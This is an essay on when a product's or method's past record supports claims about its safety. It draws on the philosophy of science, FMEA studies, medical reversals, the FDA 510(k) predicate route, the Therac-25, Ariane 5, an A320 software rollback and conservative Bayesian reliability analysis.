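Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about theories. Current theories make remarkably accurate predictions, and Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that this would be a miracle unless they were at least approximately true. Bas van Fraassen disagreed in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He compared theories to mice, which run from cats because species that couldn't cope with their enemies no longer exist. Scientists likewise discard theories whose predictions fail, so we should expect the remaining ones to predict well.

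If van Fraassen is right, a theory's survival shows that it is good at whatever scientists select for, but not necessarily that it is true. The same reasoning applies to assurance methods. If engineers drop methods whose approved products fail, the methods that last should be good at preventing failures. If companies drop methods that delay approval, the methods that last should be good at getting products approved quickly.

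It therefore matters who selects and by what standard. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science*, says the philosopher K. Brad Wray holds that scientists' own interests and preferences determine what counts as success. On this view, a theory only has to do better than its existing rivals. Van der Merwe objects that this would make science as prone to fashion as art. He thinks its standards are more stable because scientists insist on claims that observation could refute.

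Wray's picture probably fits safety engineering better than it fits physics. Observation could in principle refute a claim of one failure in a billion hours, but operators may retire a fleet before that happens. In the meantime, a method stays in use largely because the people who use it think well of it.

The usual reply to van Fraassen is that selection doesn't explain why any particular theory works. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* quotes an analogy from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. Strict entry rules explain why the Wimbledon finalists are great players, but explaining why one finalist is great requires describing how she plays. Park adds in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism* that van Fraassen's account reverses cause and effect if it is meant to explain one theory's success, because a theory's true predictions come before its survival and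 cause it.

The coincidentalist paper's answer is a story about a company that supplies psychics. A customer picks a three-digit number at random, and a woman called Clara names it correctly. The customer then learns that 100,000 people guessed and that the company picked Clara from those who were right. About 100 of the guessers would be right by luck, so Clara's success may be pure coincidence and needs no further explanation.

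The paper concedes that Clara was right only once, whereas good theories keep being right. This difference matters for assurance methods. Suppose 100 companies each use a different method, and every method has a one in ten chance of a false pass at each approval. After ten approvals, about 35 companies will have had no false passes. If the other 65 copy them, every method still in use will have a perfect record, but about one in ten of the next approvals will still be a false pass. Leplin's demand for an explanation is good practical advice here, because an engineer who knows how a method catches faults has a reason to expect it to keep catching them, which a lucky record doesn't provide.

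### Two hospital teams and one process

Researchers can also test an old method directly, as they have with failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals borrowed from engineering in the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, note that several patient safety bodies have endorsed it, including the Joint Commission in the United States. They describe their study as the first to evaluate the method's validity in healthcare, so the endorsements came before the test.

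In 2009 the researchers recruited two teams, each with members from several professions, from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. The teams separately analysed the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They mapped the process, listed ways it could go wrong, and scored each failure for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", which is meant to show what failures to deal with first.

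Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed markedly, so the teams would have directed the hospitals' money and effort to different problems.

The small overlap suggests that both teams missed a lot. If they had drawn independently from one pool of failures, all equally easy to think of, the pool would contain about 50 × 50/17, or 147. The two lists together contain 83 different failures, so more than 40% of the pool would be missing from both. This estimate is rough because some failures are easier to think of than others, which would make the true pool larger, while real differences between the hospitals would make it smaller.

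Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses. These were the most common type of incident in the reports, and neither team had thought of them.

The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This comparison is weaker evidence against the method, because staff report only a small fraction of errors. In one study that Shebl and colleagues cite, voluntary reports captured about 1% of prescribing errors. The omitted doses are stronger evidence against it, because under-reporting can't explain why the teams missed something that did appear in the reports.

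The risk priority number is a product of scores that are only ranks. A severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first total but only 24 to the second, even though the second failure was already more severe. A rare failure that is almost always fatal can also get the same number as a common but trivial one.

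Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) reviewed the wider evidence in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?* and concluded that the method takes a lot of time and lacks both reliability and validity for ranking failures. But they thought it was valuable to bring different professions together to map the process. This could help explain the method's popularity, because people who find the meeting useful may credit the numbers.

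These results may not hold for engineers. Two teams in one trust are a small sample, and a hospital ward is harder to analyse than a pump. Engineers often know exactly what a part should do and have records of how similar parts failed, so two engineering teams would probably agree more. But multiplying ranks causes the same problem in any industry.

### When doctors test standard treatments

Medicine offers a much larger set of tests. Treatments aren't assurance methods, but doctors also trust many of them because other doctors have used them for years. Researchers can test a treatment by giving it to some people and not to others, which they can't easily do with aviation standards.

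In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed every original article that a leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40.2%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result they call a reversal. In 138 (38.0%), it was better, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive. The established practice was therefore better in about half of the tests that gave a clear answer.

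Researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of medicine doesn't work. Later counts also found lower shares. One of them, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), counted only randomised trials and removed apparent reversals that a systematic review had refuted. Another, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, covers cancer journals.

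| Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Even the lowest share is about one in eight, and doctors were already using all of these practices outside trials.

An example from Herrera-Perez and colleagues shows how a useless practice can last. Doctors used compression stockings as early as the 1930s, and national guidelines later recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In 2009 a trial compared about 1,260 stroke patients who wore thigh-length stockings with about 1,260 who didn't. Clots developed in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Harmful side effects occurred in 5% of those with stockings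 and 1% of the others.

A doctor who gave every patient stockings would have seen nine in ten avoid a clot and might reasonably have believed that the stockings worked. Only the comparison group showed that nearly as many would have avoided one without them. Certifiers are unlikely to learn more from experience than doctors did, because plane crashes are far rarer than clots. Engineers often understand a single component better than doctors understand the body, so they rely less on experience alone. This is less true of a whole approval process, which depends on how people behave.

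People may keep using a practice even after a clear test shows that it doesn't work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that practitioners give up ineffective practices slowly and with resistance. In *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) write that decisions to abandon practices have historically depended on evidence, social values, cultural tensions and politics, though not necessarily in that order.

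## Medical devices approved by resemblance to older ones

Doctors' trust in old treatments is mostly informal, but US law turns similar reasoning into a procedure for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this procedure, called the 510(k) route after a section of the law. According to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of the devices that need a review before they reach the market go through this route.

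Before 1976, devices generally reached patients without any FDA review, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). A law passed that year created three classes of device by risk and planned a stricter procedure, premarket approval, for the riskiest. The FDA first had to classify everything on the market, and the Institute of Medicine explains that Congress intended the 510(k) route, now 50 years old, as a temporary measure to help with this.

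### How a device gets clearance

The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer names a *predicate*, an older device to compare the new one with. It is usually a recently cleared device, but the FDA accepts any legally marketed one, including devices that came through 510(k) themselves.
2. The manufacturer shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. It compares the technology of the two devices, such as their materials and design. If they differ, it has to show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.
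4. The FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". If it isn't satisfied, the manufacturer may have to apply for premarket approval.

The evidence usually comes from the laboratory. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* notes that the 510(k) route generally exempts devices from clinical trials. This is sensible for a thermometer with a new casing, because a company can compare the old and new models' readings in the same water bath.

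Similarity is only useful if the old device is safe, and the FDA can largely rely on the device being legally on the market as evidence that it is.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a socket. In metal-on-metal implants both parts are metal, while many other designs use a plastic socket. Surgeons had tried metal-on-metal hips decades earlier and largely given them up because of premature wear and loosening. Manufacturers later revived the idea because such joints seemed to shed less material. One revived design was DePuy's ASR XL. In 2010 DePuy recalled about 93,000 ASR implants worldwide, after British data showed that about one in eight patients with the XL needed another operation within five years.

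*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's chain of predicates and finds 95 different devices. Manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so an implant could resemble one predicate in its socket and another in its ball, even if no patient had ever received the combination. Many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. Long use had produced useful evidence against these discontinued devices, but they could still serve as predicates.

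The general problem is called *predicate creep*. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes it as a cycle in which the FDA repeatedly clears devices that differ slightly from their predicates, for instance in their materials, power source or place in the body. Each device in a chain can closely resemble the one before it while the last has little in common with the first. Small losses of safety can also build up if each device only has to be about as good as its predicate.

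Such a chain can start with very little evidence, as surgical meshes show. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before the 1976 law, and six had no public summary of their evidence. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and presented no clinical data.

These cases show that the route can let a bad design through, but they don't show how often. Researchers traced the hip implant's ancestry because it had failed. A successful implant might also have dozens of predicates that nobody had properly assessed.

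### The Institute of Medicine's criticism

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. In 2011, the institute's committee concluded that the process lacked the legal basis to be a reliable screen for moderate-risk devices and could not be turned into one (Medical Xpress, *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process*, 2011). The committee wanted a new system, with closer monitoring of devices after they went on sale. It also urged the FDA to deal with 26 types of high-risk device that were still being cleared through 510(k) (Infection Control Today, 2011).

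The committee argued that a finding of equivalence can't establish a device's safety when nobody has established the safety of the predicate. It did not say that devices cleared in this way were unsafe.

FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the FDA and the industry both disagreed with the proposal to abandon the route. The FDA preferred to improve it, and the main trade association objected to replacing it with something untried. Pilot (2011), in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, argued that American device makers had improved or extended millions of lives and that increasingly burdensome regulation was driving research abroad. He has a point about delay, since a clinical trial for every redesigned syringe would be expensive and doctors would learn very little from it. This supports trusting comparisons when engineers understand the differences and the predicate is known to be good, but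 the argument is much weaker for a new combination of hip parts.

Congress has kept this route to market. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance with four best practices for choosing a predicate, including avoiding devices recalled for design problems, but the draft left the legal standard unchanged.

### Devices based on recalled ones

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied what happens when a predicate has a dangerous defect. They began with the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers then traced the devices' predicates and descendants:

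| Devices examined | What the researchers looked for | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| All 156 recalled devices | An earlier Class I recall of the same device | 44 (28%) |
| 127 whose predicates they could identify | A predicate with a Class I recall | 56 (44%) |
| 104 that later served as predicates | A descendant with a Class I recall | 50 (48%) |

The study started with recalled devices, so these shares don't show that recalled predicates are riskier than others. To test this, Kadakia and colleagues compared devices descended from recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants were 6.4 times as likely as the controls to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

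*An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023) reports the FDA's reply that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route. Recalls can be this rare overall and still be more common among devices with recalled predicates. If one control device in 1,000 had a serious recall, about six in 1,000 devices with recalled predicates would have one. Most devices in either group would have no serious recall, but an assessor would still want to know which group a new device belonged to.

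In comments published by Medical Xpress (2023), Kadakia said the results show how using unsafe devices as a basis for approval increases future risks. The study cannot establish that this practice causes the added risk. A careless company may build both the predicate and its successor, and regulators may look harder at devices related to a recalled one. Matching removes only the differences that researchers match on. Eric Henry, an industry adviser interviewed by Schmitt (2023) in *Expert*, points out that a company may have fixed the recalled device, or that a later change may have caused the recall. Kadakia told the Yale Daily News (2023) that researchers still had to determine whether the old and new recalls had the same reasons.

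Only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. A ban on recalled predicates would have missed many of these cases, because nobody had discovered the problem yet.

The study also offers some support for the idea behind 510(k). If resemblance to a dangerous device predicts danger, resemblance to a device with a good record should be some evidence of safety. A companion study of 35,176 devices, led by Alexander Everhart, found a similar pattern. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none, the University of Minnesota reports. Devices with older predicates were recalled slightly less often, with a recall risk about 7% lower for each one-standard-deviation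 increase in the predicate's age.

Recall rates are a poor way to compare the 510(k) route with premarket approval, which demands more evidence, because riskier devices go through the stricter route. Heart valves need premarket approval and thermometers don't, because a faulty valve is much more likely to kill. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with 510(k) devices.

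### The Therac-25

A new product can also inherit a component whose faults did no harm in the old one. The best-known example is the Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine whose record was too short for a proven-in-use claim. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the FDA let the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), market it through the 510(k) route.

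AECL had developed two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company. Both were existing designs with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which stopped the beam if something was out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these interlocks and relied on software instead. One programmer developed the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code and borrowing routines from the Therac-20.

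The interlocks mattered because the machine had two modes. It could treat patients directly with electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that simulator tests and field use had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

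The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman received an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She told the technician that he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. After a second overdose, in Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It modified the switch mechanism and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed burns, that claim was one reason the hospital didn't suspect the machine.

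In the spring of 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses. In both cases the operator had entered X-ray mode by mistake and quickly changed it to electron mode. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software had not registered it. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, which only a fast typist could trigger.

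Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then checked whether his Therac-20 had the same software fault. He had noticed that fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students corrected their entries in unusual ways, and some of these corrections triggered the fault. But the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the fault blew a fuse instead of burning a patient.

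The Therac-20's record was therefore weak evidence about the safety of its software. Suppose software commands a dangerous beam once in 1,000 treatments, and the interlocks fail to stop it one time in 10,000. A machine with both will injure one patient in 10 million treatments. Without the interlocks, the same software will injure one in 1,000. The first machine could go for decades without hurting anyone, mostly because of its interlocks. To judge the software, an engineer would need to know how often the interlocks had to act. The blown fuses in Chicago were evidence of this, but nobody recognised it until after the deaths in Texas.

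Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, so extensive past use of software doesn't guarantee that it will be safe in a new machine. They also warn against blaming the accidents on one bug. AECL documented the software poorly and did little testing of it separately from the machine. In January 1987 a different fault caused another overdose at Yakima. The software checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. A routine added one to the variable on each pass, but every 256th pass returned it to zero, and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments.

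AECL then announced new hardware safeguards, including an interlock on the turntable. But in its next safety analysis, AECL still assigned a single rate to all software failures, which it justified by the machine's "historical performance". *The Therac-25*, Leveson's 30-year retrospective, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use. Before relying on an old product's record, an assessor should find out what protected people from its faults and check that the new product has the same protection.

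### Medical devices that use machine learning

Many medical devices, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, now include models trained on data. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by November 2024. The FDA had cleared nearly all such devices through 510(k). The list passed 1,200 devices in 2025.

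Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, half within about 14 months. Only 13 of the 43 had reported a clinical performance study.

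Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 had been recalled. This is almost the same as Lee and colleagues' figure for AI devices, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to fail.

The recall figures probably miss many problems. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the software. Faults are also less likely to surface in a device that few hospitals use. This may be one reason publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may also contribute.

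### Updates agreed in advance

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, but they normally need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes to medical devices can cause problems. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall, though this may be partly because companies modify troublesome devices more often.

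Since December 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. FDA guidance issued in December 2024 calls for the plan to contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

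A hypothetical program that detects bleeding in brain scans might have a plan that lets the company retrain the model on scans from new hospitals. Before each release, the company would have to test the new version on scans not used for training, from the kinds of patients and scanners the program is meant for. The plan might require the program to find at least 92% of bleeds and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans. The company would also have to check that the rest of the program still worked, keep records of the results and tell users what had changed. If the new version found only 91% of bleeds, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

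The plan requires test results for each update that meet limits set in advance. It doesn't automatically require a new clinical trial, and the FDA doesn't normally review the results before release. The results are still better evidence than resemblance alone, because they measure how the new version performs. The law also limits predicate creep. If another company names the program as a predicate, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one updated under the plan.

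The tests can become less reliable if the company reuses the same scans. If it tests 20 new versions that are all slightly too poor to release, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company can guard against this by testing the version it wants to release on a fresh set of scans.

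## How much of an old record still counts after a change

Few products with good records stay the same for long. Developers retrain medical programs, for example. People also start using products in new places. After a change, the old record no longer describes quite the same thing, but discarding it would waste useful evidence. How much of it still counts depends partly on whether the product changed or its conditions of use did.

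### The same software in a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its builders had reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, the unit that works out a rocket's position and movement, and the platform's software. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number never got that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number went over the limit and the platform shut down. The backup platform had just failed in the same way because it ran identical software.

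The fault had been present on the Ariane 4 flights that used this software, and another thousand such flights would not have exposed it. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) attributes the accident to a mistaken belief that Ariane 5 was no harsher an environment for the platform than Ariane 4. Engineers could have tested that belief on the ground by running the software with Ariane 5's planned flight path, but nobody did before the launch.

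### A new version in the same aircraft

Airbus had the opposite problem in 2025, when the software changed but the aircraft and the conditions it flew in stayed the same. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 was cruising over Florida when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the autopilot corrected this after about four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which summarizes the American investigators' preliminary report, says the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries.

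On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem was in version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace L104 with an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA has since replaced that emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which warns that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. The directive still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue event.

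The reversal was quick. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and on 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft might need it and that the work would take three hours on each.

This kind of radiation was not new. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, and suspects that this happens quite often at cruising altitude. Aircraft usually tolerate these errors because several computers check each other, and some software also keeps three copies of critical data. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function without enough of this protection, but says this is a guess. The American investigation was still open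 when he wrote in May 2026.

Very little of the A320 family's decades of service was evidence about L104. Going back to L103+ gave airlines a version with a longer record of its own. This works only while the older version is available and compatible with the rest of the aircraft. It is also temporary, because manufacturers change software for good reasons, and EASA's newer directive already allows airlines to install later versions.

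Some airlines avoid the problem by not updating. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that American airlines have put off updating the 737 MAX's flight management software because of bugs. The old version's record still counts for them, but they also keep any faults the new version would have fixed.

### The worst case for a replacement

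Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much an old system's record can support a claim about its replacement. They assume that an assessor knows the old system's probability of failure on demand, p, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. Such claims are common. "Substantial equivalence" for medical devices is one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had worked out what these claims imply about reliability.

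They answer with conservative Bayesian inference, taking the worst case for each of two possibilities. With probability c the new system is no worse than the old one, and the worst that this allows is a failure probability of exactly p. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and because the assessor has given no limit on how much worse, it might fail every time. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

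c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

Suppose the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. If we assume that a worse system would fail on every demand, the new system's expected failure probability is 1 − 0.9999 × 0.9, or about 10%. That is about 1,000 times the old system's, even though the new system seemed to need only a small amount of trust.

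Almost all of the 10% comes from the assessor's doubt about the change. If the old system were 100 times better, failing once in a million demands, the worst case would still be about 10%. To bring the worst case down to one in 1,000 without any testing, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the new system is no worse. So a longer record for the old system helps little unless there is also a very strong argument about the change.

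Any doubt about the old system makes matters worse. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident in the replacement. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts add up to about 11%.

### What a few tests can do

No engineer expects a replacement to fail every time, and a single successful test rules that out. After n successful tests, the worst case is a system that fails often enough to matter but still had a fair chance of passing all n. The table applies the method to the same example, with p at one in 10,000 and c at 90%.

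| Tests of the new system, no failures | Failure probability of the bad system in the worst case | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails every time | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 260 |
| 100 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 880 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 9,600 |

The first ten tests reduce the figure by a factor of 26. After 1,000 tests, the assessor can expect about one failure in 7,200 demands. Someone who knew nothing about the old system, and treated every failure probability as equally likely, would expect about one in 1,000 after the same tests. The old record is therefore worth a lot when combined with some tests of the new system.

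This advantage is gone after 10,000 tests, because the new system's record alone would then support an estimate of about one in 10,000. The worst case never falls below the old system's failure probability, however many tests the new one passes, because "no worse" includes "exactly as bad" and the assessor has given no reason to rule that out.

The floor disappears if the assessor has reason to believe the old system might have no faults. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 successful tests, the worst case is still about one failure in 1,000 demands. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, the worst case falls to about one in 27,000. Examining the old system in detail can therefore strengthen the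 case for the new one more than extra years of service would.

### Why the old record makes an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might take the probability distribution for the old system's reliability, based on its long record, as the prior for the new system and update it with the new system's tests. Littlewood and colleagues show that this simpler approach gives a result that is too optimistic, even though it gives the new system no credit for being better.

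Suppose an old system has a 90% chance of being good, meaning it fails once in 10,000 uses, and a 10% chance of being bad, meaning it fails once in 10. Engineers then build a replacement that is certain to be no worse. If the old system was good, the new one is equally good. If the old one was bad, the new one is ten times better and fails once in 100 uses.

Before any tests, copying the old distribution is cautious, because it gives an expected failure probability of one in 99 when the right figure for the new system is one in 920. Suppose the new system then passes 100 tests. Under the copied distribution, a bad system fails once in 10 uses and has almost no chance of passing them all, so the result is near proof that the system is good, and the expected failure probability falls to one in 10,000. But after the engineers' improvement, a bad system fails only once in 100 uses and passes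 100 tests 37% of the time. The right figure is therefore about one in 2,000, five times as high as the copied distribution gives.

The size of the error depends on the number of tests. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. After 1,000 tests of the replacement, the copied distribution is only slightly too optimistic. After 100,000 tests, it gives an expected failure probability of about one in 112,000, while the worst case for an assessor who is certain that the replacement is an improvement is about one in 38,000.

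The old record helps even in that worst case. The standard calculation, which ignores the old system, needs about 175,000 successful tests to support one in 38,000 with 99% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% confident in the improvement, 100,000 tests support about one in 8,800, which the standard calculation can support with about 40,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. An assessor with serious doubts about a change may do better to ignore the old record and test the new system alone.

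### Where confidence in a change comes from

How much the old record still counts now depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which practitioners have given c a numerical value. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) describe several kinds of evidence that could support such a value.

The strongest reason to keep counting an old record comes from the design of the change. If engineers add an independent monitor that can shut a reactor down, and change nothing else, the new system should fail only when the old one would have failed too. It is then at least as reliable as the old system, however reliable that was. Some doubt remains because additions occasionally interfere with the system they are meant to protect.

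Fixing a bug is less certain to help, because the fix can introduce another bug. Salako and colleagues would limit the confidence c according to how often similar fixes have made things worse. In the large software systems where another fix was as likely to do harm as good, c would be only 50%, and without tests the worst case would be a failure on half of all demands. Better development methods are even weaker evidence about a particular replacement. They may produce better systems on average, but this replacement could have turned out unusually badly, or the old system unusually well despite a poor process.

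A company that updates its product often can keep a record of its updates. If it has made 50, and careful measurement showed each time that the new version was no worse, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives a probability of 51/52, or about 98%, that the next version will be no worse either. This is a method record for the company's way of making and checking updates, and it has the usual weaknesses.

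Confidence also falls as changes accumulate. If each of ten updates has an independent 2% chance of making the product worse, there is only an 82% chance that none of them does. Predicate creep in medical devices reduces confidence in the same way.

Salako and colleagues think it is too strict to accept past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions are identical. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but it rarely does. They would give the old record a little less weight after such a change, though it is hard to say how much less.

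### The same car in another season

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas. They rely on machine learning to recognise their surroundings, they have driven a very long way on public roads, and their operators keep changing the software and moving into new cities.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) begins with a case where only the conditions change, not the software. A car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be in the same city in spring and summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road, such as a cyclist pulling out in the rain.

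In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% in summer. This is one reason the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

With 200 summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so on average a winter scenario counts for about an eighth as much as a summer one. After 1,000 winter scenarios, further winter driving adds very little. These numbers come from a worked example, not real cars, and an assessor with different beliefs would get a different ratio.

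The benefit levels off because winter driving can show that the car isn't bad in winter, but can't rule out the assessor's other worry, that the car is good in winter and bad in summer, perhaps because more children play near the road. This is possible even if a lower share of summer scenarios are difficult, since the car may be particularly poor at one kind that becomes more common. Only summer driving, or a better analysis of the differences between the seasons, can settle this.

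### When a longer record stops helping

Salako and colleagues give a similar example about two cities. A company has tested a car in City A without a fatal crash and wants to use it in City B. The assessor needs 95% confidence that the car has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles in City B, roughly the rate for American drivers. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that in each city. Without evidence from City A, reaching 95% confidence would take 75.5 million miles in City B without a fatal crash.

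The table uses their formula for an assessor who is 95% confident that City B is no worse for the car than City A.

| Miles in City A without a fatal crash | Miles needed in City B without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| Very few | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

At first, a longer clean record in City A saves a lot of driving in City B. The saving is greatest when the City A record reaches about 460 million miles. Beyond that, more clean miles in City A make the task in City B harder.

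This happens because the assessor's 5% doubt leaves room for a car that is nearly perfect in City A and dangerous in City B. A moderately good car would probably have had a fatal crash in 100 billion miles, so a record without one largely rules out such cars and leaves those that are nearly perfect in City A. In the worst case, all of the 5% doubt falls on nearly perfect cars that are dangerous in City B.

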